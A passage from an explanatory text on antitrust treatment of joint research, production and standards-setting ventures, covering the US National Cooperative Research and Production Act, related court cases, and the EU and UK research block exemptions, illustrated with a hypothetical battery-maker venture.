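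Suppose the battery makers' venture breaks the antitrust laws and a carmaker proves that this cost it $10 million. The carmaker's legal costs are $2 million. Three years pass between the injury and the judgment, and simple interest at 5 percent a year adds $1.5 million where the Act provides for it. For simplicity, the other cases include no interest before judgment.

| Conduct that caused the loss | Legal test | Damages | Interest | Plaintiff's legal costs | Total |
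|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research described in a valid notice | Rule of reason | $10 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | $13.5 million |
| The same research, with no notice | Rule of reason | $30 million | None | $2 million | $32 million |
| Research on a second chemistry that the notice does not cover | Rule of reason | $30 million | None | $2 million | $32 million |
| An agreement on the price of existing cells | Per se rule | $30 million | None | $2 million | $32 million |

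The notice reduces the total owed by more than half, but by less than two thirds, because the plaintiff still recovers its legal costs and also gains interest. The interest could grow, since customers may take many years to notice that an invention arrived late. After ten years at the same rate, the interest would be $5 million.

The carmaker could recover as much in damages for the price agreement as for joint research conducted without a notice, but it would win the price case far more easily because the per se rule would apply.

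### What the Act leaves in place

The Act grants no immunity. A research venture that harms competition more than it helps is still illegal, and even single damages can be ruinous if the loss is large. Representative Peter Rodino told the House, "We are creating no exemptions for anticompetitive behavior." Forming a venture can still violate the Clayton Act's merger provision.

The government can still sue. Wright thought it might become the main plaintiff against research ventures, because private parties now had less to gain from suing. Filing a notice does not prevent a government investigation. The Department of Justice says that its staff read each notice partly to decide whether to open a preliminary inquiry, and that they publish it in the Federal Register either way.

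Private parties can also still seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. The Act changes the rule on legal fees in such cases but not the remedy itself. For a competitor, stopping or delaying a venture may be worth more than damages. Wright gives the example of Chrysler, which sued to stop General Motors and Toyota from jointly making small cars in the United States. Chrysler dropped the case after winning some concessions, one day before it announced a similar venture with Mitsubishi.

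For these reasons, some partners who had already filed a notice also asked for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. MCC, the computer research company that had campaigned for the Act, began this process before Congress passed it. In December 1982 the department said that it would not challenge MCC's formation but would review each research program separately. It cleared the programs in March 1985. The department can still sue after issuing a favourable letter if the venture turns out to harm competition.

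The department's reviews could be stricter than the Act. One senior official's rule of thumb was that a venture was legal if the partners could lawfully have merged. Critics replied that, under this test, harmless research by firms with large shares of existing product markets would be illegal. The department approved the venture of all four American pump makers, however, so it did not apply the test mechanically.

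### Codification or certainty

Critics called the Act unnecessary because it largely codified existing law, and its guarantee of the rule of reason removed a danger that had never materialized. Wright agreed that codification alone was unlikely to increase research much. In a 1985 University of Georgia survey of industrial organization economists, 85 percent of respondents predicted more joint research, but they most often expected the increase to be negligible.

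Supporters answered that the Act was meant to provide certainty. Senator Joseph Biden wanted to reassure firms already prepared to invest in joint research that the antitrust laws did not stand in their way. In 1993, Congress likewise found that clarification was useful because businesses might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle. Congress thereby conceded much of the critics' argument about the old law, but a mistaken belief can still stop a project. Reagan (1983) had made a more ambitious claim for the original, broader bill, promising in *Statement on Proposed Legislation To Improve Industrial Productivity and Competitiveness* that it would "greatly enhance" the country's productivity.

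Partners who filed a notice under the Act knew which test a court would apply and that it would not triple the damages, but they still could not know whether they would pass the test. Morron writes that a venture may need to be large to work efficiently, but that a larger venture is also better able to restrict output, and that firms cannot tell in advance which of these a court will see. As before 1984, partners who think the best size for their project is 40 percent of the research market can either build it and hope to justify it later, or settle for something smaller and less efficient. A safe harbour for ventures below a certain market share would have helped small projects, but Congress never seriously considered one, perhaps because the conditions would have been hard to write.

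Wright's main objection was that the Act protected joint ventures too generously. Partners need only file a short description of their project to receive the limit on damages, whether they are two small firms or the whole industry, and the description contains almost no information about the danger to competition. Wright suggested limiting how long a protected venture could last, reviewing very large ventures when they filed, requiring partners to show what efficiency gains they expected, and making ventures license their results to outsiders for a reasonable royalty. MCC's founders had proposed compulsory licensing after three years, and the company's bylaws gave its members exclusive use of new technology for three years before MCC could license it to others.

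## The extensions to production in 1993 and standards in 2004, and the Act in court

The 1984 Act covered joint work only up to the prototype. If two battery makers invented a new cell in their joint laboratory, the Act covered the laboratory and the licences, but not a factory they then built together to make the cell. A customer who won an antitrust suit over the factory could still collect treble damages. By 1989 some business leaders and academics were urging Congress to extend the Act to joint production.

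### The dispute over joint production

Members of Congress introduced at least six bills on the subject in the first half of 1989 (Ball 1991, *Rule of Reason Analysis in Intellectual Property Joint Ventures*). Some would only have added production to the 1984 Act, one would have covered only high-definition television, and another would have let the government certify ventures in advance. On June 5, 1990, the House passed a bill that only added production, but the Senate did not vote on it. In the next Congress, the Senate passed a similar bill, but the House adjourned without acting on it.

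Supporters argued that protecting research alone wasted much of its value. Bringing an invention to market often costs more than making it, and they thought many firms could not bear that cost and risk alone. They also argued that development is a cycle, in which engineers find a design's faults when they try to manufacture it and then return to the laboratory. If the battery makers must separate once the prototype works, each has to learn to manufacture the cell alone, and neither learns from the other's mistakes. Because product lives were getting shorter, the cell might be out of date before either had finished. Supporters added that firms in Japan and Europe already used joint production ventures, and that foreign competition would stop American partners from colluding.

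Stockdale (1993), in *Antitrust and International Competitiveness*, disputed all of this. Stockdale argued that joint research deserves special treatment because competitors can often copy a discovery cheaply. Sharing the cost in advance helps most with basic research and with work of little commercial value, such as research on safety or pollution. This justification is much weaker for a factory, because competitors cannot obtain its output, such as batteries, by copying.

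Stockdale also thought that joint production did much more harm to society than joint research. Partners who share a factory have to decide how many cells to make, whereas research partners need never discuss output. A shared factory can also weaken price competition even if the partners never agree on what to charge their customers. Suppose each battery maker has its own plant and can make a cell for $80. If one of them offers $95 to a carmaker that now buys from the other, it earns $15 on each cell. Now suppose that they own a plant equally and have it charge each of them $100 a cell. The same offer loses $5 a cell. The bidder's half of the plant's profit does not make up for that loss, because the plant sells the same number of cells whichever partner wins the customer. Neither firm can gain by undercutting the other below $100.

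The critics also doubted that firms needed the law, because courts already judged production ventures under the rule of reason, the agencies were friendly to legitimate ventures, and the number of ventures was growing. Stockdale concluded that existing law hindered only ventures with substantial market power, which were the most likely to harm customers. Ball was sympathetic to joint ventures but expected a guarantee of the rule of reason to help little as long as judges with limited business experience decided what was reasonable.

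The critics had the stronger argument about whether legislation was needed, as they had in 1984. But supporters could reply that a factory costs far more than a laboratory, so uncertainty about treble damages might matter more. Congress sided with the supporters and passed the National Cooperative Production Amendments on June 10, 1993. Its findings, printed in the U.S. Code, describe cooperation between independent firms as "often essential for successful technological innovation" and list both innovation and profitable commercialization as sources of higher living standards.

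### What the 1993 amendments changed

The 1993 amendments renamed the law the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. They also changed the term "joint research and development venture" to "joint venture" and added "the production of a product, process, or service" and related testing to the list of qualifying purposes. A venture that makes things but does no research can therefore qualify. Production partners get the same three protections as research partners.

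Congress answered some of the critics' fears through the exclusions. The partners may divide the factory's output among themselves, but the Act does not protect an agreement on how to market it to anyone else. It also does not protect agreements about what they make outside the venture, or exchanges of information about that production beyond what the venture reasonably requires. The partners cannot simply pool their old plants, because a venture that uses existing facilities must make a new product or use a new technology, a condition that had appeared in the earlier Senate bill.

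The exclusions do not cover the venture's own output. If the battery makers still make most of their cells in separate plants, they cannot use the Act to protect an agreement about those plants. But if they move nearly all production of the new cell into the shared factory, their decision about how much it makes also determines how many of those cells both firms can sell. The Act covers that decision, so a plaintiff has to prove under the rule of reason that it harmed competition.

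Congress also wanted the factories, and the jobs, in the United States. The House bill that Stockdale describes would have denied protection to any production venture in which foreign entities controlled more than 30 percent of the ownership. The Senate version asked instead for "substantial benefits" to the American economy, such as more skilled jobs. The final law has neither test. Under section 4306, the U.S. Code's *Application of section 4303 protections to production of products, processes, and services*, the limit on damages covers joint production only if it meets two conditions:

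- The main production facilities are in the United States or its territories.
- Every partner, and everyone who controls a partner, is either American or from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans no less favourably than its own people and companies.

A Korean-owned battery maker could therefore join a production venture in Ohio without its partner losing the limit on damages, as long as Korean law gave American firms equal treatment. If the two built the factory in Mexico, they would lose the limit, but courts would still judge the venture under the rule of reason. Section 4306 does not apply to research, so their laboratory could be anywhere.

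### How competitors bend a standard

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the dimensions of a plug or the strength of a boiler wall. Competitors usually write standards together, through private bodies whose committees consist largely of industry volunteers. A good standard lets different firms' products work together and spares buyers from checking each one for safety. But a committee can also ruin a competitor by declaring its product unsafe.

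That happened to Hydrolevel, a small maker of devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a time delay, unlike the one made by the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that dealt with such devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for a written inquiry to the society about whether a device with a delay met its code. The chairman helped write the inquiry and then drafted the reply, which wrongly described such devices as unsafe. The society sent the reply on its stationery, and McDonnell & Miller used it to take Hydrolevel's customers.

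In 1982 the Supreme Court held the engineers' society itself liable, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court reasoned that the society had lent its reputation to these officials and was best placed to stop them from abusing it. Excusing societies that did not know what their officials were doing would have encouraged them not to check.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved a much larger group. Indian Head began selling plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, when almost all conduit was steel. It asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic in the 1981 edition of the National Electrical Code, which many local governments adopt as law. One of the association's expert panels agreed. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras 2019) reproduces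 the Supreme Court's account of what followed. Final approval required a simple majority of the members attending the association's 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel interests, and they agreed to pack the meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against plastic.

They recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 to make them members and get them to the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Critics of plastic conduit worried that it might give off toxic fumes in a fire, so the vote could have looked like a safety decision, but few of the recruits could have followed the technical discussion. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them.

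A jury found that the steel group had restrained trade unreasonably and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before trebling. Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and antitrust law generally does not punish lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members included firms with a financial interest in the result, and because the jury's award covered the harm the code itself did in the market. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit competition, but only because a fair procedure keeps interested firms from biasing the outcome.

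### The 2004 extension

After the Hydrolevel case, standards bodies risked suits over the conduct of people they did not employ. Congress responded on June 22, 2004, with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, which amended the 1984 Act again. The 2004 law gives standards bodies the same three protections, including the limit on damages if they file a notice.

The protection covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, using it to test whether products conform, and setting a standards body's patent policy. It does not cover price fixing, market division, or exchanges of commercial information that the standard does not reasonably require. To qualify, a body must follow procedures that include openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, in line with a 1998 government circular on standards.

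The 2004 Act does not protect the firms that take part in writing standards. Its definition of a standards development organization does not "include the parties participating" in it, and a separate rule leaves the law on those parties unchanged. According to the findings printed with the Act, plaintiffs often name standards bodies as co-defendants, although the bodies seldom lose, have little money for lawyers, and do not profit from any violation. Congress feared that without relief they might write fewer standards. These reasons do not apply to a company like Allied Tube, which stood to gain a great deal from keeping plastic out of the code. If the same events happened today, the fire association could ask for the Act's protection, but the steel companies would still face treble damages.

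The law firm Venable (2004) reported significant criticism of this choice, because a standards body cannot write standards without its participants. A company that fears treble damages may not let its engineers take part, even though the law protects the body itself. But if Congress had covered participants too, it would have reduced the penalty for what the steel companies did.

The requirement of balance is hard to apply. ASTM International, a large standards body, requires that producers never outnumber users, consumers and other voting members on a committee. Contreras cites a 1978 study by Robert Hamilton, which found that smaller working groups dominated by industry did much of ASTM's detailed drafting. Consumers often lack the time or expertise to take part. A quota can also give a tiny group as many votes as a large one. Federal policy on standards in 1980 called for inviting all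 interested groups but did not fix their shares. A plaintiff may therefore plausibly challenge a body that believes it is balanced.

### The Act in court

Judges have said very little about these provisions. *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (Dougherty, 1999) found no decisions applying the Act or its 1984 predecessor, and only a handful that mentioned either, mostly in footnotes on other subjects. In 1989 the Supreme Court cited the 1984 Act as indirect support for the rule that states may let indirect purchasers, who buy a product through a middleman, sue under state antitrust law. In a case against Visa, a Utah judge refused to make the plaintiff's task harder because of the Act's policy, since that was a matter for Congress.

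The closest case to a test that Dougherty found was *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc.* (1995), in the federal district court for Massachusetts. Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment, IBM and other computer makers had set up the foundation in 1988 to develop a version of the Unix operating system. The foundation needed security software and chose a competitor's product over Addamax's. Addamax sued the foundation, Hewlett-Packard and Digital in 1991, claiming that the computer makers had used their joint buying power to force down the price of security software and drive Addamax out of that business.

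The foundation had registered under the 1984 Act. The district court noted that the statute offers some antitrust protection to registered ventures, but it let the case go to trial. The judge tried causation first and found that the foundation's conduct had not been a material cause of Addamax's failure. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that finding in 1998 and said in a footnote that the foundation's registration had "no direct importance for the issues before us". It also explained that a genuine venture making a new product will rarely face the per se rule, even for its decisions on what to pay suppliers. Section 4302 guarantees something close to this, but the court relied on ordinary antitrust law.

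3GPP, the body that writes the global standards for mobile phones, was a defendant in *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Co.* (2012), a case before Judge Robert Kelly. TruePosition made technology that locates mobile phones, which American networks use to find people who call 911. It claimed that Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent had conspired to keep its technology out of the 4G standard. The three companies' employees chaired important 3GPP committees and had allegedly broken 3GPP's rules to exclude the technology.

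3GPP asked to leave the case because TruePosition accused it only of failing to act. Kelly refused, relying on the Hydrolevel decision. He held that the chairmen could bind 3GPP when they used the authority it had given them, even if they broke its rules and it had no motive to harm TruePosition. His opinion does not mention the Act. The Act might not have helped 3GPP at that stage, since it changes the test and the damages but not Hydrolevel's rule on who is liable for a chairman's conduct. In July 2014 the court dismissed 3GPP after a settlement (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *TruePosition, Inc. vs. LM Ericsson Telephone Company, et al*, 2014). Ericsson (2014) announced its own settlement the same month, in which TruePosition withdrew its allegations and Ericsson paid nothing.

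The 2004 extension finally came up directly in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, in the federal district court for Northern California. NSS Labs, which tested cybersecurity products, belonged to a standards body for such tests in which sellers of the products outnumbered testers. It claimed that the body and several sellers had written a standard for testers and then boycotted testers that did not follow it. The defendants argued that the 2004 Act ruled out the per se claim.

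In June 2019 the Justice Department, which was not a party, filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019). The department argued that the sellers' majority raised a factual question about whether the body had the balance of interests that the Act requires, so the court could not presume that the Act applied. The body answered that this reading would make the statute largely ineffective. According to its lawyers at the firm Schwabe, if the department's view prevailed, standards bodies would have to prove at trial that they qualified. By then they would already have paid for discovery, the expense they most wanted to avoid.

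The court declined to decide that question and dismissed the claims in August 2019 on other grounds, including that the standard was voluntary and appeared on its face to help competition, and that the members' vote to adopt it did not show a conspiracy to boycott. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October but dropped the case on December 3, according to Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019).

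### Advising firms with so little case law

Part of the reason for the lack of decisions is that a court needs to consider the limit on damages only if the plaintiff wins. Addamax lost, TruePosition settled and NSS Labs dropped its case. Judges also usually apply the rule of reason to joint ventures without relying on the Act. Some plaintiffs may never have sued because a notice had reduced the damages they could win, but there would be no record of those cases.

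Dougherty writes that lawyers hesitate to rely on a law no court has tested, but courts cannot test it until lawyers raise it. Dougherty still thought it safer to base plans on the Act than on an undeveloped judge-made doctrine, because a statute applies to everyone within its scope.

Even legal advice can reflect unfamiliarity with the Act. In *Standard-Setting Organizations Can Be Risky Business for Their Members*, Braverman (2013) suggests that standards bodies consider registering and lists the rule of reason and the recovery of legal fees among the advantages, but the Act grants both without registration. Braverman's other recommendations would be sound even without the Act: keeping committees diverse, following a written agenda, taking minutes, and leaving a meeting that turns to improper subjects.

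The battery makers should file a notice, but their lawyer cannot point to a ruling on how much detail the notice needs or when a restriction is "reasonably required". They would be unwise to adopt a clause they could defend only under the Act. It is safer to design the venture to pass the ordinary rule of reason and to rely on the Act only to limit damages if they lose.

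## The European exemption for research agreements

Two battery makers planning a joint laboratory in the European Union do not have to notify anyone. They check their contract against a regulation issued by the European Commission, the EU's executive body and main competition enforcer. If the contract meets the regulation's conditions, the ban on anticompetitive agreements in Article 101(1) does not apply, and a customer cannot win damages for the contract under that article. If it does not, the partners must judge for themselves whether the contract is lawful, and a court or an authority may later disagree.

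### Four regulations since 1985

The Commission was never very suspicious of joint research. In a 1968 notice, it considered that firms could generally do research together, up to the point of industrial use, without breaching what is now Article 101(1). It worried more about partners who promised to do no other research in the same field, because each gave up the chance to get ahead of the other. It was also wary of partners who jointly made products from the results or jointly licensed them.

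The European Commission adopted its first exemption for research, *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 418/85* (1985), on December 19, 1984, ten weeks after President Reagan signed the 1984 Act. Competitors qualified only if together they produced no more than 20 percent of the products their research might improve or replace. The Commission wanted several independent "poles of research" to survive in every industry. If the partners also exploited the results together, the exemption lasted five years after the first sale, and longer if their share stayed at or below 20 percent.

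The 1985 regulation listed restrictions that partners could accept, such as a ban on independent research in the same field during the project, and common clauses that were normally harmless, such as a duty of confidentiality. It also listed forbidden terms, including limits on the partners' prices and quantities. If a contract contained a restriction that was on none of these lists, the partners could submit the contract to the Commission, and it became exempt unless the Commission objected within six months.

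*Commission Regulation (EC) No. 2659/2000* (2000), in force from 2001 to 2010, simplified the rules by dropping the lists of permitted clauses, so partners below the market share limit could agree to anything the regulation did not forbid. It also raised that limit to 25 percent and extended the exemption period after the first sale to seven years.

The next regulation, in 2010, kept both numbers and extended the exemption to research that one firm pays another to do. An agreement no longer lost the whole exemption if it included a promise not to challenge a partner's patents or not to license the results to outsiders, though the promise itself was still not exempt.

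In September 2019 the European Commission began an evaluation of the 2010 regulation, which suggested that it had been useful. The current version, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066*, took effect on July 1, 2023 and changed little. As Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements* explains, the Commission put the rules on earlier know-how and on joint exploitation into separate articles and defined some terms more clearly. Agreements that met only the old conditions had two years to adapt. The regulation expires on June 30, 2035.

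### Which agreements qualify

The current regulation covers joint research, research that one partner pays another to do, and the joint exploitation of results from either. Research ranges from theoretical study to demonstration plants, much as in the 1984 Act. Exploitation means making or selling the resulting product, or licensing the technology behind it. One contract can therefore cover a new battery from the first experiment to its sale, as long as the battery could not exist without the research results and those results are patented or secret.

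The battery makers can set up a shared team or company, hire an outside laboratory together, or divide the tasks between their own laboratories, but they need an actual research project. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) give the example of three leading renewable energy companies that sign a memorandum on their long-term research goals. The memorandum is too general to qualify for the exemption, but for the same reason it does not restrict competition. The companies must check each later project separately.

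Many projects need no exemption because they do not restrict competition. According to the Commission, this is generally true of basic research, and of projects whose partners lack market power and are not competitors because neither could soon have done the work alone. An earlier summary by the law firm Bristows, *The Research and Development Block Exemption (RDBE)*, also includes most collaborations that end before the partners jointly exploit the results. The exemption therefore matters most to competitors who want to develop a product together and then make or sell it together.

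### Access to results and earlier know-how

Every partner must have full access to the final results, including patents and know-how, as soon as they are available, and must be free to use them for further research and for commercial purposes. If one battery maker could keep the finished chemistry for itself, the market would have one supplier of the new cell when it might have had two.

The rule on commercial use has exceptions. Universities, research institutes and contract laboratories may agree to use the results only for further research. The partners may also specialize, with one selling the new cells to carmakers and the other selling them for solar power storage. If only one partner makes the cells, it must fill the other's orders, unless they sell the cells jointly or agree that only the manufacturer will sell them. Every partner must keep the right to use the results for further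 research.

Partners who will exploit the results separately must also share some of what they already knew. Suppose that the new cell works only with a secret coating process that one battery maker developed years earlier. That firm must let its partner use the process, though it can keep the rest of its secrets. It may charge for that use, but not so much that the partner effectively cannot afford it.

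These conditions affect the terms partners negotiate in a way that the 1984 Act does not. A firm with much better technology than its partner may prefer to give up the exemption to keep control of its know-how.

### The 25 percent limit

If two or more partners compete with each other, their combined market share must not exceed 25 percent when they sign the agreement. The relevant market is the one for existing products that the research could improve, substitute or replace. The Commission gives the example of compact discs, which replaced vinyl records although they belonged to a different market. Makers of today's cells therefore cannot avoid the limit by arguing that their new chemistry will be a different product.

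A firm counts as a competitor, even before it has sold anything, if without the agreement it would probably have made the investments needed to enter the existing market within three years. That prospect must be realistic, not just theoretical.

Partners normally calculate their market shares from the value of the previous year's sales. If that year was unusual, they use a three-year average, which helps in industries where a few large orders determine which firm has the largest share. If they have no sales figures, they can use other reliable information, such as research spending. Shares include those of parent companies and subsidiaries. When one firm pays for the research, it must also include the shares of every other firm it pays to develop the same product, because it could otherwise tie up an industry's research through separate contracts.

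Suppose two battery makers sell 12 and 10 percent of the electric car cells in the EU. They agree to develop a better cell and, if they succeed, to make it in a shared factory. Their combined share of 22 percent is low enough to qualify for the exemption if they meet the other conditions, but it would have been too high under the 1985 regulation.

The exemption lasts as long as the research does, and then for seven years from the first sale of the new cell in the EU. During those years the partners' success cannot cost them the exemption. If the cell is so good that their combined share reaches 40 percent, the agreement stays exempt, because the Commission wanted to give partners time to earn back their investment. When the seven years end, they must check their share again:

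- If it is still 40 percent, the exemption ends.
- If it is 25 percent or less, the exemption continues. Should the share rise above 25 percent later, the partners keep the exemption for two more calendar years after the year in which this first happened.

If the partners' product goes on sale after June 2028, the regulation will expire before their seven years are up, so they depend on what the Commission puts in its place.

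If two other battery makers, with market shares of 16 and 12 percent, sign the same contract, their combined share is 28 percent, so they have no exemption, even during the research. Their agreement is not presumed illegal, but they must assess it under Article 101 itself. They first ask whether it restricts competition and, if it does, whether it meets the four conditions of paragraph 3.

The Commission discusses a similar case in its guidelines. Two makers of a vehicle component, with market shares of 15 and 20 percent, combine their research to make the component more fuel-efficient but continue to manufacture and sell it separately. They have three other significant competitors. The component has a life of three to five years, and one of the major manufacturers has brought out a new version in each of the last three years. The Commission concludes that the venture is unlikely to restrict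 competition appreciably, and that it would probably meet the four conditions even if it did.

The battery makers with 28 percent could rely on this reasoning if they had several inventive competitors, but their shared factory would weaken their case because joint production is more likely to raise prices than joint research alone. They would also need evidence that customers gain. Closing one of two research programmes saves the firms money, but the Commission counts that saving as a benefit to customers only if the product is likely to arrive sooner or the research is more likely to succeed.

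The difference between 22 and 28 percent is mainly one of certainty, because the smaller pair can rely on a sales figure while the larger pair needs a lawyer's opinion about the whole industry. Any fixed limit will treat some similar ventures differently. Sales are also the wrong measure for some partners, since a firm may sell few batteries and still have the best laboratory in the field.

The battery makers from earlier examples have 60 percent of the market, far above the limit. The Commission is particularly concerned when powerful sellers of an existing product are also the only firms researching its replacement, because they may delay the new product. It has the same concern when a large seller teams up with a small firm whose invention threatens the large seller's business.

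### Clauses that forfeit the exemption

Even partners with a tiny market share lose the exemption for the entire agreement if it contains a "hardcore restriction". These are the main ones:

- limits on a partner's research in unconnected fields, or on its research in the same field after the project ends
- limits on output or sales
- fixed prices for the new product, or fixed fees for licensing it to others
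- bans on "passive sales", meaning sales to customers who approach the seller without any prompting, in particular territories or to particular customers
- measures that make it hard for buyers to get the product from resellers elsewhere in the EU

The exceptions are generous to partners who exploit their results together. The partners may set production targets for a shared factory. They may fix the price to their immediate customers if a joint team or a jointly appointed agent does the selling. They may also agree not to sell competing products while the joint exploitation lasts. The regulation even lets them agree to give up all other research in the same field while the project runs, although in 1968 the Commission regarded this as one of the main risks of joint research.

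The 2010 regulation created a milder category of restrictions, which includes clauses that bar partners from challenging each other's patents after the project ends and some bans on licensing outsiders. The partners have to assess such a clause separately, but the rest of the agreement stays exempt if the clause can be separated from it.

The Commission or a national competition authority can withdraw the exemption if the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one of the four conditions of Article 101(3). The authority has to prove both. It might withdraw the exemption, for example, if the project leaves outsiders too little research capacity to do their own work, or if the partners refuse without good reason to exploit or license their results.

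Withdrawal affects only the future, so the partners are not liable for the years when they relied on the exemption. The Commission seems to use this power rarely. Its guidelines cite two decisions, one from 1991 about car sales and one from 1992 about ice cream, both under other block exemptions.

### Firms competing to invent something new

A limit based on existing sales cannot work when no product is on the market yet. For example, two companies racing to develop the first vaccine against a virus each have a market share of zero. The regulation does not treat them as competitors, because neither supplies, or could soon supply, a product that the vaccine would improve or replace. Their joint research is therefore exempt, whatever their position in the race. Early research that is not aimed at a particular product is also exempt.

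The Commission knows that this can protect a harmful agreement, and its guidelines give an example. Companies A and B have each built a prototype of a miniature electronic component that would create an entirely new demand. Nobody else is working on anything similar. Both expect to be ready in about 18 months, and both believe that whichever company finishes second will not recover its investment. They agree that B will abandon its prototype and that a joint venture will develop A's and supply both companies. Together they expect to finish in less than a year.

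This agreement is exempt when the firms sign it if it meets the other conditions. But the Commission concludes that it would probably withdraw the exemption and prohibit the agreement. Customers would get the component some months earlier but lose the second version and the competition that was driving both firms.

Withdrawal may come too late in such a case. The Commission points out that a company may be unable to revive a project it has abandoned. By the time an authority acts, B's engineers may have moved on to other work.

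In its 2022 draft, the Commission proposed to deal with this at the start. According to Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023), firms competing in innovation would have qualified for the exemption only if at least three other research efforts competed with theirs. A and B had no such competitors, so they would not have qualified.

The Commission dropped the test from the final regulation. It states in the recitals, the regulation's introductory paragraphs, that agreements between firms that do not compete as suppliers will eliminate competition in innovation only in exceptional cases, and that it can withdraw the exemption in those cases. The test would also have been hard to apply because companies keep early research secret. Partners could seldom have been sure how many others were working on the same idea or how far they had got,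 so they could have lost the exemption through an honest mistake.

The United Kingdom, which has written its own rules since leaving the EU, adopted a test of this kind anyway. *The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022* has the same 25 percent limit for existing products. For agreements signed since January 1, 2024, firms competing to invent something new must also be able to identify at least three competing efforts or capable outsiders. An outsider counts if it has a comparable project or could start a suitable one on its own. To decide this, the partners consider factors such as the outsider's money, staff, patents, earlier research and ability to exploit the results in the UK.

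Suppose that a Korean company is also developing the miniature component, at a similar stage to A and B, and that two other manufacturers have the engineers and money to begin. Those three companies would be enough for A and B to pass the UK test. A university project that A finances would not count, because A is involved in it. Counting firms that have not started makes the test easier to pass, but the partners must guess what other companies could do.

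The UK government made minor amendments to the order in *The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026* (2026) but left this test unchanged. The amended order expires at the end of 2035.

The British rule is better at stopping two leading firms from ending their competition in research, because they cannot rely on an exemption. The EU rule is better for small firms with an original idea and no known rivals. They would fail the British test, which counts rivals, even though their project may depend on working together. It is hard to know which problem is more common, because secrecy hides most early research from the authorities as well.

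### What partners may tell each other

Partners in joint research have to exchange information, some of it commercially sensitive. An exchange that is objectively necessary for the project and proportionate to its aims does not restrict competition if the research agreement itself does not. Exchanges that go further fall under the general rules on information exchange, which the European Commission covers in a chapter of its 2023 guidelines.

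The basic principle is that each firm must decide independently how to act in the market. It may watch its competitors and adapt intelligently to what they do, but it may not contact them to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans if the aim or effect is to change the normal conditions of competition.

Competitors can break the law by exchanging information, even if they promise nothing about prices. The exchange may amount to a "concerted practice", in which competitors coordinate and then act accordingly in the market. Authorities may presume that a firm that takes part and stays active in the market uses what it has learned, unless the firm proves otherwise.

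The Commission explains several ways that information helps firms collude. Competitors who know each other's intentions can reach a common understanding without stating it. Firms already in a cartel can use sales figures to find out which members are cheating and punish them. They can also spot a new company entering the market and aim their price cuts at it. Both old and current figures can be used for this kind of monitoring.

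Sharing can also harm the firms left out, if most of their industry pools data they need to compete. The Commission cites its 2022 decision on Insurance Ireland, an association whose data exchange covered 98 percent of the relevant market. Members can reduce this problem by setting fair and transparent conditions for joining, and they may charge a reasonable fee.

Under the guidelines, information about prices, costs, capacity, production, customers, and plans to enter or leave a market is usually sensitive. Information about standards, public policy, general technology, and non-confidential health and safety matters that concern the whole industry usually is not. The battery makers could therefore discuss why a widely used electrolyte catches fire, but they should not discuss when each of them plans to stop using it, because a company's own plans for adopting a technology are sensitive even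 when the technology is familiar.

Government encouragement does not remove the risk, as the American carmakers learned in the smog case. The Commission says that firms sharing test results under an EU law meant to reduce animal testing may exchange what the law requires, but no other technical information and nothing that reveals their market strategy. It suggests that they give their data to an independent trustee, who combines it so that nobody can tell which company supplied which figure.

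### The car emissions decision

On July 8, 2021, in case AT.40178, the Commission fined two carmaking groups €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust. The agreement involved Daimler, BMW and three Volkswagen group companies (Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche). The Commission had never before treated an agreement solely about technical development as a cartel.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. To remove them, the carmakers used a system that injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills, both of which drivers dislike.

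The companies met regularly to discuss this technology. According to the Commission, between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding about how much AdBlue an average car would use and exchanged sensitive information about it. Each company could then be confident that the others would not offer a car that cleaned its exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

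The Volkswagen group paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. All the companies admitted their part and settled. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because this kind of case was new, and Volkswagen received a further reduction for cooperating with the investigation.

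Any of these companies could lawfully have decided on its own to do no more than the law required. They broke Article 101 by removing their uncertainty about what the others would do. Without the agreement, BMW would have had to consider that Daimler might advertise a cleaner car, so it might have built a better system. Complying with emission limits was no defence, because the limits set a minimum standard and left the companies free to compete to do better.

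The European Commission told the carmakers that it had no objection to some of their other joint work, which covered a standard filler neck for the tanks, common quality standards for AdBlue, and software for dosing it. Its 2023 guidelines cite the case as an example of a research agreement that served as a tool for a cartel. The stated purpose was to develop components for a new cleaning system, but the companies used the cooperation to limit how good the system would be. The Commission treats such an agreement as a restriction "by object", so it does not have to prove any effect on the market.

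The case closely resembles the American smog case of 1969, but it is a clearer precedent because this time the carmakers admitted what they had done. They also settled, so they brought no appeal in which a court could test the Commission's reasoning.

### The European and American approaches compared

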